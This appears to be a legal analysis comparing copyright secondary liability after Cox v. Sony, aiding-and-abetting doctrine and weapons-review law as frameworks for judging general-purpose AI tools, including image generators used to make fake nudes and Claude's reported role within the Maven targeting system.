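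The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more. The justices warned that the failure to develop filters would not have been enough alone.

Lower courts also had a broader rule, dating from 1971, that made a company liable if it knew about somebody's illegal copying and materially contributed to it, even if it hadn't encouraged anyone.

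### Cox and the meaning of "tailored"

Cox Communications supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address on its network from which somebody had apparently shared music illegally. Cox warned subscribers, suspended them after repeated notices, and could end their service after 13. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury nevertheless awarded the labels $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each.

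On 25 March 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. An appeals court had ordered a new assessment of damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement, because it had supplied a service to people it knew would use it to infringe. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for this only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored to that infringement". Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough.

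Thomas defined a service as "tailored" to infringement if it isn't capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses. This test depends on what people could do with the service, although the word "tailored" suggests that judges should ask what it was designed for. Under his definition, a service designed for infringement isn't tailored to it if the service is also capable of such lawful uses.

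Thomas took this definition from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in Grokster. As Ochoa points out, the word "tailored" never appears in that opinion. Thomas also said that his rule follows patent law. But under the patent statute, the seller must know that the item is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, and the item must lack substantial lawful uses. Thomas's definition omits the first requirement, which concerns design, and keeps only the second.

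This test doesn't quite match any of the four senses of designed purpose. A service isn't "tailored" to infringement if a substantial lawful use is possible, even if the company wants infringement, the service's features help with it, and most users infringe. The company's aims matter only for inducement, which the copyright owner must support with evidence of specific acts, such as advertising. A developer who released an ordinary model while privately hoping that people would misuse it would not be liable.

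Nobody knows exactly how much lawful use counts as substantial. In Grokster, about 10% of the files on the network appeared to be lawful to share. Three justices thought this was enough to protect the software under the Sony rule, three thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak, and the other three didn't decide the question.

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out a third kind of claim without good reason. The Court had said in Grokster that copyright owners could still use older rules of fault-based liability, including the one for aiding and abetting (deliberately helping someone else do wrong).

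Under the older rules, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Sotomayor gives the example of a person who hands someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could treat the supplier as intending to help with the shooting, even if he didn't want anyone to be shot. Under the majority's rule, an internet provider could sign up a customer without risking liability even if the customer explained that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

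She also thought that the majority had made part of a 1998 statute pointless. That part protects internet providers from copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Few providers will need that protection if they are no longer liable for serving repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the statute only creates defences and doesn't make anyone liable.

Sotomayor would still have ruled for Cox because Cox knew so little about who was infringing. A notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole hospitals or universities.

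### Terrorists, doctors and gun dealers

Sotomayor drew her account of aiding and abetting from two recent cases outside copyright. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove its accounts, and recommended its posts through their algorithms. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reasoning that they had treated ISIS like their more than a billion other users and had not encouraged it.

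The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* reprints passages in which Justice Elena Kagan later contrasted that case with one from 1943. Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, sold morphine to a small-town doctor named John Tate. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. The pharmacy offered him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors were using it to supply illegal trade. The Court held that a jury could convict the pharmacy.

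Direct Sales presumably cared about selling morphine and not about what happened to Tate's patients. A's seller, who says he wants only the income, is in much the same position. If he offered discounts to the customers who undressed the most people, a court would probably not accept that he was indifferent to how they used A.

Kagan wrote the opinion in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025). Federal law bars most suits against gun makers over criminal shootings, but the case concerned an exception for a gun maker that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico accused seven American manufacturers of aiding and abetting illegal sales to cartel traffickers. The Mexican government estimated that, as of 2021, smugglers were bringing 200,000 guns a year into the country from the United States, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies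 Blanket Immunity*.

The justices had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. They still ruled unanimously against Mexico because it had not identified specific illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with, or even named the dealers who made them. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who then sold to dealers, and Mexico's own complaint said that the manufacturers supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

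Mexico also alleged that the manufacturers had designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartels. It pointed to military-style rifles, guns with Spanish-language names or images from Mexican history, and serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan replied that the rifles were widely legal and that many ordinary people bought them. The Spanish names might appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans" as well as to cartels. She added that federal law didn't require permanent serial numbers, and that failing to improve a design isn't the same as joining in a crime.

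Unlike A's single button for undressing people, a Spanish name on a pistol has another possible justification, so it would not show a bad purpose under Miller's test. But knowing that law-abiding people might like a feature doesn't tell us why the manufacturer added it. Marketing plans might have shown the reason, but Mexico lost before it could demand them, because a plaintiff must first allege facts that make a guilty explanation plausible.

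The appeals court had been more sympathetic to Mexico. It imagined a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer standing together at the border, passing ten guns to ten customers, eight of them well-known agents of the cartel. The manufacturer then adjusts its advertising to suit the cartel and supplies more guns. The judges thought this was fairly close to what Mexico alleged. But the imaginary manufacturer looks more like A's seller than like Smith & Wesson, because it can see who the buyers are and changes its behaviour to attract them. Mexico had not shown that the real companies did this.

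### The two generators under the copyright rule

The Cox rule might apply directly to some fake nudes. A woman who took the original photograph herself would normally own its copyright, so she could argue that a fake nude made from it is an illegal adaptation. For other claims, the rule is only an analogy, but a useful one, because judges in other fields face the same question about suppliers.

A's seller is liable for inducement because he advertises A as a way to undress people in images. He is also liable because A has no substantial lawful use. If 500 of A's 10,000 images showed adults who had asked for them, he could argue that this 5% is a substantial lawful use, but his advertising would still make him liable.

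B's maker isn't liable by either route, because B has millions of lawful uses and its maker doesn't promote abuse. The maker would still not be liable even if it had received a notice about each of the 10,000 abusive images, or had known it could cheaply prevent most of them. In a design-defect case, by contrast, the availability of that cheap fix would be the main evidence against the maker.

The regretful seller would probably escape liability too. Every customer uses his tool to undress people, but clothing shops could still use it lawfully. This reverses the odd result under the Restatement's test of reasonable alternative designs, which favoured A's seller over him. A court might deny him this protection by holding that a use nobody has ever paid for isn't commercially significant. He would certainly lose it if he advertised to people searching for fake nudes.

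The table compares the current rule with the alternatives, assuming that each could apply to fake nudes.

| Rule | A | The regretful seller's tool | B without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Liable | Not liable unless he promotes undressing | Not liable |
| No substantial lawful use | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge and material contribution, as before Cox | Liable | Liable | Liable for users it knew were abusing the tool |
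| Aiding and abetting, on Sotomayor's account | Liable | Probably liable | Possibly liable for users it knew were abusing the tool |

The two approaches based on knowledge could make a large practical difference to B. Suppose 2,000 accounts were each used to make five of its abusive images. If the maker learned of the abuse after each account's first image and closed the account, it would prevent 8,000 images, provided nobody came back under another name. Sotomayor excused Cox because it couldn't tell who was infringing, but B's maker may have the account, the uploaded photograph and the request. Under the majority's rule, the maker could keep all 2,000 accounts open without becoming liable for contributing to their users' abuse.

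### Whether knowledge should count

In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, Lyons (2026) defends the decision, arguing that it protects innovation and puts liability on those most responsible for the harm. The Betamax supports his argument. If Sony had been liable because many of its customers copied illegally, it might have had to withdraw a machine that other people used lawfully. Suppliers who fear liability also tend to refuse too much. B's maker could avoid almost all of its legal risk by refusing to draw people, but that would be a large loss to illustrators.

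The defence is particularly strong for internet access. Cutting off a connection because one person shared songs would also cut off that person's family or colleagues. Ochoa thinks the majority went too far, but he agrees that this penalty is disproportionate and concedes that lower courts should find the new rule relatively easy to apply.

The rule also avoids the problem in Viscusi's experiments, where jurors tended to punish companies more for having studied a danger. Under Cox, a company can investigate how people misuse its service without creating evidence that makes it liable for contributory infringement. But the rule also gives the company no reason to act on what it finds.

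Critics object that a supplier's knowledge and control now have almost no effect on its liability. Ochoa argues that Thomas overlooked the difference between a product and a service. After Sony sold a video recorder, it had no contact with the buyer and no way of knowing what he copied. A service provider deals with its users continually, so it can stop helping a user once it learns what he is doing.

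Trademark law shows that a different rule is workable. In Inwood v. Ives (1982), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Companies have operated under that rule for more than 40 years. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to argue that Cox undermines the rule.

The criticism applies more strongly to B than to Cox. B's maker can refuse one request without affecting any other, and someone who loses an account with an image generator can still apply for jobs and talk to a doctor online. A rule that makes sense for an internet provider may therefore be too lenient on B's maker.

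Control still matters for vicarious liability, a separate claim that the justices did not consider in Cox. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it didn't know the infringement was happening. The appeals court had cleared Cox of this because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. B's maker could supervise its users, so the result might depend on how it charged them. If it charged for each image, it would earn money from every abusive one, but if it charged a flat fee, the plaintiff would have to show that the ability to make fake nudes attracted customers. It seems odd that a victim's claim should depend on the pricing, since B's maker could prevent the abuse equally well either way.

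### Cox in the AI cases

The decision soon affected claims against AI developers. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein had allowed newspapers to pursue claims against OpenAI over infringement by users of its products. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied partly on the newspapers' many examples of infringing output, including more than 100 pages from the New York Times. After Cox, the newspapers gave up their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to users' infringement, and Stein dismissed those claims permanently in August 2026. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

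In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the decision to help developers of general AI tools in the same way. It advises that knowing about misuse should not by itself make these developers liable. But it warns that courts will still look at design choices, marketing and internal messages, and that building a workflow specifically for unauthorised copying could create liability.

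A case against the chipmaker NVIDIA shows how a general system can contain a purpose-built part. NVIDIA offers a toolkit for training language models, and authors alleged that it included scripts for downloading and preparing the Pile, a dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that its toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many lawful uses. On 5 May 2026, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the judge considered the scripts separately from the toolkit, and that the authors had alleged the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. The judge also held that supplying the scripts could count as inducement even if NVIDIA had never advertised an illegal use.

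By this reasoning, A's seller couldn't protect himself by adding a tool that removes red eyes from photographs, because a court could consider the undressing button separately. B's maker would likewise lose its protection for an undressing button if it added one. The approach works less well when the abuse comes from a general ability. B has no separate part for undressing people, because it does this with the same trained parameters it uses to draw bodies in medical illustrations.

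A general system can also lose its protection because of its marketing. MiniMax sells its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that MiniMax had advertised it with pictures of their characters. In May 2026, a federal judge in California held that this allegation was enough for a claim of inducement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

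Some judges may also find ways to count a company's knowledge of infringement against it again. A photographer alleged that Twitter did nothing after he sent it more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures. Six days after the Cox decision, another federal judge in California let his claims proceed, partly because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that a company that ignores notices about specific works may still be at risk. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and insufficient action can't establish liability. All of these judges were deciding whether claims could proceed, so they took the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

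### Who makes the image

The analogy between AI and a video recorder or an internet connection is weak in two respects. One is that an AI supplier can often see and change more. Thomas noted that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their services and can't directly control it. A company that runs its own model can usually read the requests, check the results and block some of them. It also chose how to train the model. The difference is smaller for a model that people download and run themselves, because its maker may know no more about how people use it than Sony knew about how people used its video recorders.

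The other difference is that a model produces the harmful material itself. A Betamax copied a broadcast that its user chose, but B generates the body from a user's photograph and short request. The studios suing MiniMax alleged that Hailuo's pictures often contained costumes, backgrounds and other details that the user had not asked for. The judge let them pursue claims that MiniMax infringed their copyrights directly and that it helped its users infringe them.

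AI companies resist this description. The search company Perplexity argues that it isn't liable for automated answers to its users' questions, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Courts have often accepted a similar argument about copying machines, reasoning that the person who presses the button makes the copy. This argument is less convincing when the machine supplies most of the content.

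Midjourney, whose general image generator is much like B, has asked a federal court in California to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement under Cox. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that Cox still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney argued in its final brief on 25 August 2026 that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

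Even if companies like Midjourney won completely on that point, they could still face claims of direct infringement, which don't require proof of knowledge or intent. If courts decide that the company running a model makes the pictures, it could be liable for an infringing picture even if it didn't build the model for copying.

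## Weapons law on design, nature and expected use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, requires states that joined the treaty to decide whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. This review comes before any harm, whereas the copyright suits against Cox and Midjourney began after people had already made the copies. Officials therefore have to judge the weapon from its design, its likely effects and the way soldiers will probably use it.

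### Who must review a weapon

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state should never field a weapon whose use would always be unlawful, but it can field one with restrictions if its use would be unlawful only in some circumstances.

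The treaty lets each state choose its reviewers. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander with a legal adviser can conduct the review, as long as they know the law and understand the weapon. He doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because this would usually require questioning the engineers. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

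More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel are not parties, though both conduct reviews. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Israel describes reviews as the best way to keep unlawful weapons out of use, but does not say that customary law requires them.

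Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) make the opposing argument in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. They reason that a state may not use illegal weapons, so it has to find out whether its weapons are illegal, and that this duty arguably binds every state.

Buchan accepts part of this. All states must respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them, and he thinks this requires some legal check before a weapon is used. But Article 36 is broader, since it applies from the first study of a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. He also finds it awkward to infer a general custom from a treaty rule that most parties seem not to follow. Hardly anyone thinks non-parties may use a weapon without considering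 whether it is legal, so the dispute is mainly about how early they must review it and which rules they must apply.

### What they must review, and when

A weapon is something that forces can use to carry out attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence against an adversary. It includes any parts integral to it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that anyone reviewing a missile must also consider its targeting sensor. Buchan treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because it runs without a break from spotting an incoming rocket to firing an interceptor.

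A means of warfare can be equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, even if it isn't itself a weapon. A method of warfare is a way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

A weapon is "new" if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. A weapon the state already has also counts as new after a material change. In one of Buchan's examples, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if programmers change it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. A drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not need one. He thinks a change in the state's legal obligations, such as joining a treaty, also requires another review.

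Review can be fairly light while a weapon is only an idea, but should become more demanding as the weapon develops. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's word or another government's approval. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins once the state decides that it would be useful in war, so a change in the state's purpose can trigger a review even if the software hasn't changed.

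### Normal or expected use

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. Lawand and colleagues quote the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which says that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, for example. If the possibility of such misuse were enough to fail a weapon, almost no weapon would pass review.

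According to the guide, a weapon's legality depends not only on its design or intended purpose but also on how the state expects to use it on the battlefield. If engineers design a rocket for open desert and the army plans to fire it into cities, the reviewer has to consider its use in cities.

The word "expected" is less clear for rare but predictable abuse. Suppose an army knows from experience that one in a thousand uses of a weapon will be a deliberate attack on civilians. It expects those attacks in the sense that the maker of the general image generator B expects 0.1% of its images to be abusive, but they are also departures from the weapon's normal use. The commentary suggests the second reading, since it tells reviewers to set misuse aside. That makes a weapons review narrower than the design-defect rules in product liability, which may require a maker to guard against foreseeable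 misuse.

A reviewer can still address foreseeable problems by attaching conditions to an approval. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed over rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can approve it for the first set of conditions and give commanders a checklist. This resembles adding safeguards to B, except that the safeguard is an instruction to people, who may ignore it.

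### Bans that depend on design

Reviewers applying Article 36 need other rules to determine which weapons are unlawful. Some of those rules depend on why engineers gave a weapon certain features.

The clearest example is a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. It does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of a lawful military use of lasers, such as disabling optical equipment, though forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid it. Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and a ban on every laser capable of blinding someone would have deprived them of equipment they wanted to keep, so the states that agreed the protocol used design to separate the banned lasers from the rest.

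The words "one of their combat functions" prevent a manufacturer from avoiding the ban by adding a rangefinder to a blinding weapon and calling the result a general device. Generator A's seller might try something similar by adding a tool for removing red eyes. But the ban does not cover a laser designed only to dazzle people for a few seconds, even if it permanently blinds some of them at short range. The protocol protects those people only through the duty to take precautions.

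A single adverb can change what a design-based ban covers. A 1996 protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it, which allowed governments to argue that a mine had some other primary purpose. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines dropped "primarily" but kept an exception for certain anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode if someone tampers with them.

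The rules on incendiary weapons still use the phrase "primarily designed" and exclude munitions that burn only incidentally, such as those for making smoke. White phosphorus can cause severe burns, but a shell designed to make smoke with it generally falls outside those rules. Other rules limit where and how forces may fire it. A civilian burned by such a shell may well see no reason why its main purpose should matter.

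Design can also make a weapon lawful. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition if it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions and meets several other conditions, including that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. In 1907, states had agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the people who laid them lost control of them. Under these rules, design serves as evidence that a weapon will do less damage, which is close to the evidence view of designed purpose. The rules require particular features, regardless of why the manufacturer added them.

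### Bans that depend on effects

Other rules concern what a weapon does. One of the oldest protects soldiers from unnecessary suffering, which lawyers usually define as suffering that has no military benefit or is clearly excessive for the benefit gained. An army may wound an enemy soldier to stop him fighting, but may not choose a weapon that makes the wound worse for no military reason.

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether this rule depends on intention. The authoritative French text of the Hague Regulations, early rules on land warfare, refers to weapons apt to cause superfluous injury. The 1899 English translation used "of a nature to cause", but the 1907 translation used "calculated to cause", which suggests intent. Additional Protocol I returned to "of a nature to cause" in 1977. The American military's Law of War Manual still uses "calculated".

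The two phrases could lead to different results. Suppose engineers design a bullet to pierce body armour and find, after selling it, that it also breaks into dozens of fragments in the body, with no extra military benefit. The bullet is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, whatever the engineers intended. Under a strict reading of "calculated", they could reply that they never planned the fragments, but this reply would weaken with every new order, because an army that knows about the fragments and keeps buying the bullet has accepted them. The regretful seller of the clothing tool is in a similar position.

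In a product liability suit, a federal appeals court refused to call the Black Talon bullet defective because it expanded in the body as its designers intended. In war, that same expansion can make the bullet unlawful. Lawand and colleagues list a customary ban on using bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, although the United States doesn't accept a blanket ban of this kind.

A second rule based on effects bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. An accurate missile is not indiscriminate by nature, so if a commander aims it at a market, the attack is unlawful but the missile is not.

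Additional Protocol I also forbids methods and means of warfare that are "intended, or may be expected," to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. Either intention or expectation is enough, so an army can't defend itself by saying that it foresaw the damage but didn't intend it. Nor can it justify using a weapon meant to cause such damage by saying that the weapon might not work. The rule in effect combines the intrinsic view with the foreseeability view for this one kind of harm.

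### Bans that depend on the holder's purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention instead use the general purpose criterion. The chemical convention covers toxic chemicals unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities fit those purposes. The biological convention bans holding agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification.

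Chlorine purifies drinking water, and armies have also used it as a weapon. A ban based on design would miss ordinary industrial chlorine that someone keeps for an attack. A ban on everything that could poison people would stop water plants from using chlorine. Under the general purpose criterion, whether a cylinder of chlorine is lawful or a chemical weapon depends on what its holder intends to use it for. The criterion also covers substances that nobody has invented yet, which answers Hähnel's objection that no list of dangerous items is ever complete.

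A ban based on purpose is hard to verify because inspectors can't see purposes. They have to infer them from the quantity of a substance, the equipment nearby and the paperwork. A state with a large chemical industry can explain away large quantities, and a small quantity may fit a permitted purpose as well as a prohibited one. The chemical convention therefore also lists the substances of most concern, to direct routine inspections to them without limiting the ban to them. The biological convention has no inspection body of its own.

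The table summarises how the tests differ.

| Test | Example | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific design | Blinding lasers | Lasers made to blind permanently, even if they do other things too | Lasers that blind people as a side effect |
| Primary design | Incendiary weapons | Firebombs | Smoke shells that also burn people |
| Unnecessary suffering | Any weapon used against soldiers | Injuries out of proportion to any military benefit | Cruel use of an otherwise acceptable weapon |
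| Indiscriminate by nature | Any weapon | Weapons that nobody can aim or contain in normal use | Accurate weapons that someone aims at civilians |
| General purpose criterion | Chemical and biological agents | Ordinary materials that someone holds for a banned purpose | Hostile plans behind a plausible stockpile |

None of these rules applies to image generators, but similar rules would differ in which generators they covered. A ban on tools specifically designed to undress people would cover A, but not B or the regretful seller's tool. A rule based on effects in expected use would also cover the regretful seller's tool, since every image it makes is abusive. Under a general purpose criterion, a man who keeps a copy of B only to undress his colleagues would break the rule, while an illustrator with an identical copy would not.

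That last rule would be harder to enforce for software than for chemicals. A warehouse with far more chlorine than the local waterworks could use needs explaining. But one copy of an image model can make ten pictures or ten million, so an inspector couldn't infer the owner's plans from the quantity and would need to see how the owner had used it.

### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to involve AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts landmines as a crude example. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships, and most operate where there are no civilians. The ICRC treats all of them as weapons, so a state bound by Article 36 must review them.

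It is difficult to decide how well a reviewer must understand an autonomous weapon's effects. The ICRC argues that if users can't understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, using it amounts to firing blindly, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. It thinks weapons that keep learning during an attack would probably be indiscriminate for this reason. Because states disagree about what existing law forbids, it also wants a treaty to ban designs whose effects people can't sufficiently understand.

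Engineers often can't explain why a modern AI model produces a particular result, so a strict version of this argument would rule out most weapons that depend on such models. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would prioritize tested performance in realistic conditions over explanation, partly because there is no settled standard for explaining complex models. Doctors similarly prescribe drugs that work in trials even when nobody fully understands how.

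But drug trials use people much like the patients who will take the drug. An AI model that has learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and an enemy will try to create conditions the testers never thought of. Buchan worries that, without a technical explanation, a good test record could be "more luck than judgement". The drug comparison therefore works best for weapons that stay where they were tested. A good test record might be enough for a ship's missile defences, but is much less likely to be enough for a drone searching a city for individual soldiers.

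The ICRC doubts that any test could make the second kind of weapon acceptable in realistic combat. A soldier's legal status can change within seconds if he is wounded or tries to surrender. A sensor may detect almost the same movement when a soldier lays down his rifle as when he raises it to shoot.

### Systems that advise

Many military AI systems sort images, predict enemy movements or recommend targets, but do not carry out attacks themselves. A person decides what to do. Military writers call these decision-support systems, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers them.

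In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun say that autonomous weapons "execute" targeting decisions while decision-support systems "inform" them. They say states clearly have a duty to review autonomous weapons, but it is less clear how far that duty extends to advisory systems and their software. They report that the ICRC thinks the duty covers systems built into weapons and systems that influence how forces use weapons. Most states have not addressed the issue systematically.

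Buchan judges whether a system is a means of warfare by what it contributes to. A system that processes information for choosing targets qualifies, but one that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate doesn't. He applies this test to three systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks wanted men to their homes. People make the final decisions in all three cases. The Israeli military has described its systems as tools that help analysts, and has denied using AI to identify terrorists. Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help human operators identify enemy forces and structures.

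Where's Daddy? is the best example of a designed purpose making lawful use harder. The system finds men at home, where they are easier to hit than in a tunnel but where their families and neighbours are likely to be too. Buchan thinks this purpose creates a clear risk to civilians. He would have the reviewer warn commanders, require a careful estimate of civilian deaths before each strike, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller bomb. He doesn't say the system is unlawful in itself, since an attack on a fighter who is alone at home could be lawful. But a warning may not achieve much if the army acquired the system because it finds men at home.

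A system reviewed as one that only informs decisions can also come to execute them in practice, without any change to its software. Blanchard and Bruun describe automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output more than their own judgement. If officers approve every recommendation within seconds, the advisory system works much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person still gives the final approval. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many recommendations the system will produce and how many people will check them, and neither number appears in the design documents.

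### Claude, Maven and the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to apply these distinctions to a general model. American forces used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general language model, at the time.

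One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is much less certain. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

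There is public evidence that a system reportedly containing Claude was in use during the campaign, but nothing public proves that Claude suggested the school, summarised a faulty report about it or had anything to do with it.

A system's legal position doesn't depend on whether its designed purpose should change how its harms are judged. Anthropic made Claude for many uses, and a reviewer who looked only at that purpose would have no reason to call it a weapon. Maven has a different purpose, since forces use it to find and manage targets. According to Buchan, an advisory system that processes information for targeting is a means of warfare. On that view, Claude would be subject to weapons review to the extent that it did that work inside Maven, but not if it only drafted emails in another office.

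But the United States isn't bound by Article 36, and its own policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, not means of warfare more generally. Buchan quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A language model that summarises intelligence has no such effect. American lawyers could therefore accept everything Buchan says about means of warfare and still conclude that their policy didn't require a review of Claude or Maven. Reviews are usually secret, so the public can't easily tell what the lawyers concluded.

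A review might have helped if the officials' account is right. A reviewer could have set a maximum age for images of a target, or required a separate check on whether civilians had moved into a building. The pace of the campaign would have mattered too. One team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams would have had nearly half an hour. The real figures are unknown, and planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war. Even if 99% of 1,000 proposed targets were correct, ten would be wrong.

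A weapons review can't replace care in each attack. Under the laws of war, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether they use old-fashioned maps or Maven. If planners relied on an outdated record of the building in Minab, the main legal issue would be whether they could have checked it. The designed purpose of Anthropic's or Palantir's product would have very little bearing on that. The law also distinguishes deliberate attacks on civilians from incidental harm, as double effect does with the two bombers, but no public evidence shows that anybody intended to hit a school.

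### Judging by behaviour or by use

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base oversight on technical behaviour and "not system intent". They propose that a military system should receive extra scrutiny if it meets two criteria:

1. It can't work without machine learning, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
2. At least one of its AI capabilities contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with or without human oversight.

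Their examples include Maven and Lavender. Their test doesn't depend on whether advice counts as a weapon, and a company can't escape it by describing its product as a general assistant. It would cover a general model in Maven if the model helped to recommend targets. Because simple landmines don't use machine learning, the test excludes them, although the ICRC includes them.

The test depends on purpose more than its slogan suggests. A model's errors and opacity may be the same in a hospital as in a command post, so the first criterion may give the same result in both. The second can give different results because it depends on the job someone has given the system. Of the four senses of purpose in the two-generators example, this is closest to what users mainly do with a system, and what the maker wanted doesn't affect the result. Applying the test to Claude would require the information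 about its role that the public lacks.

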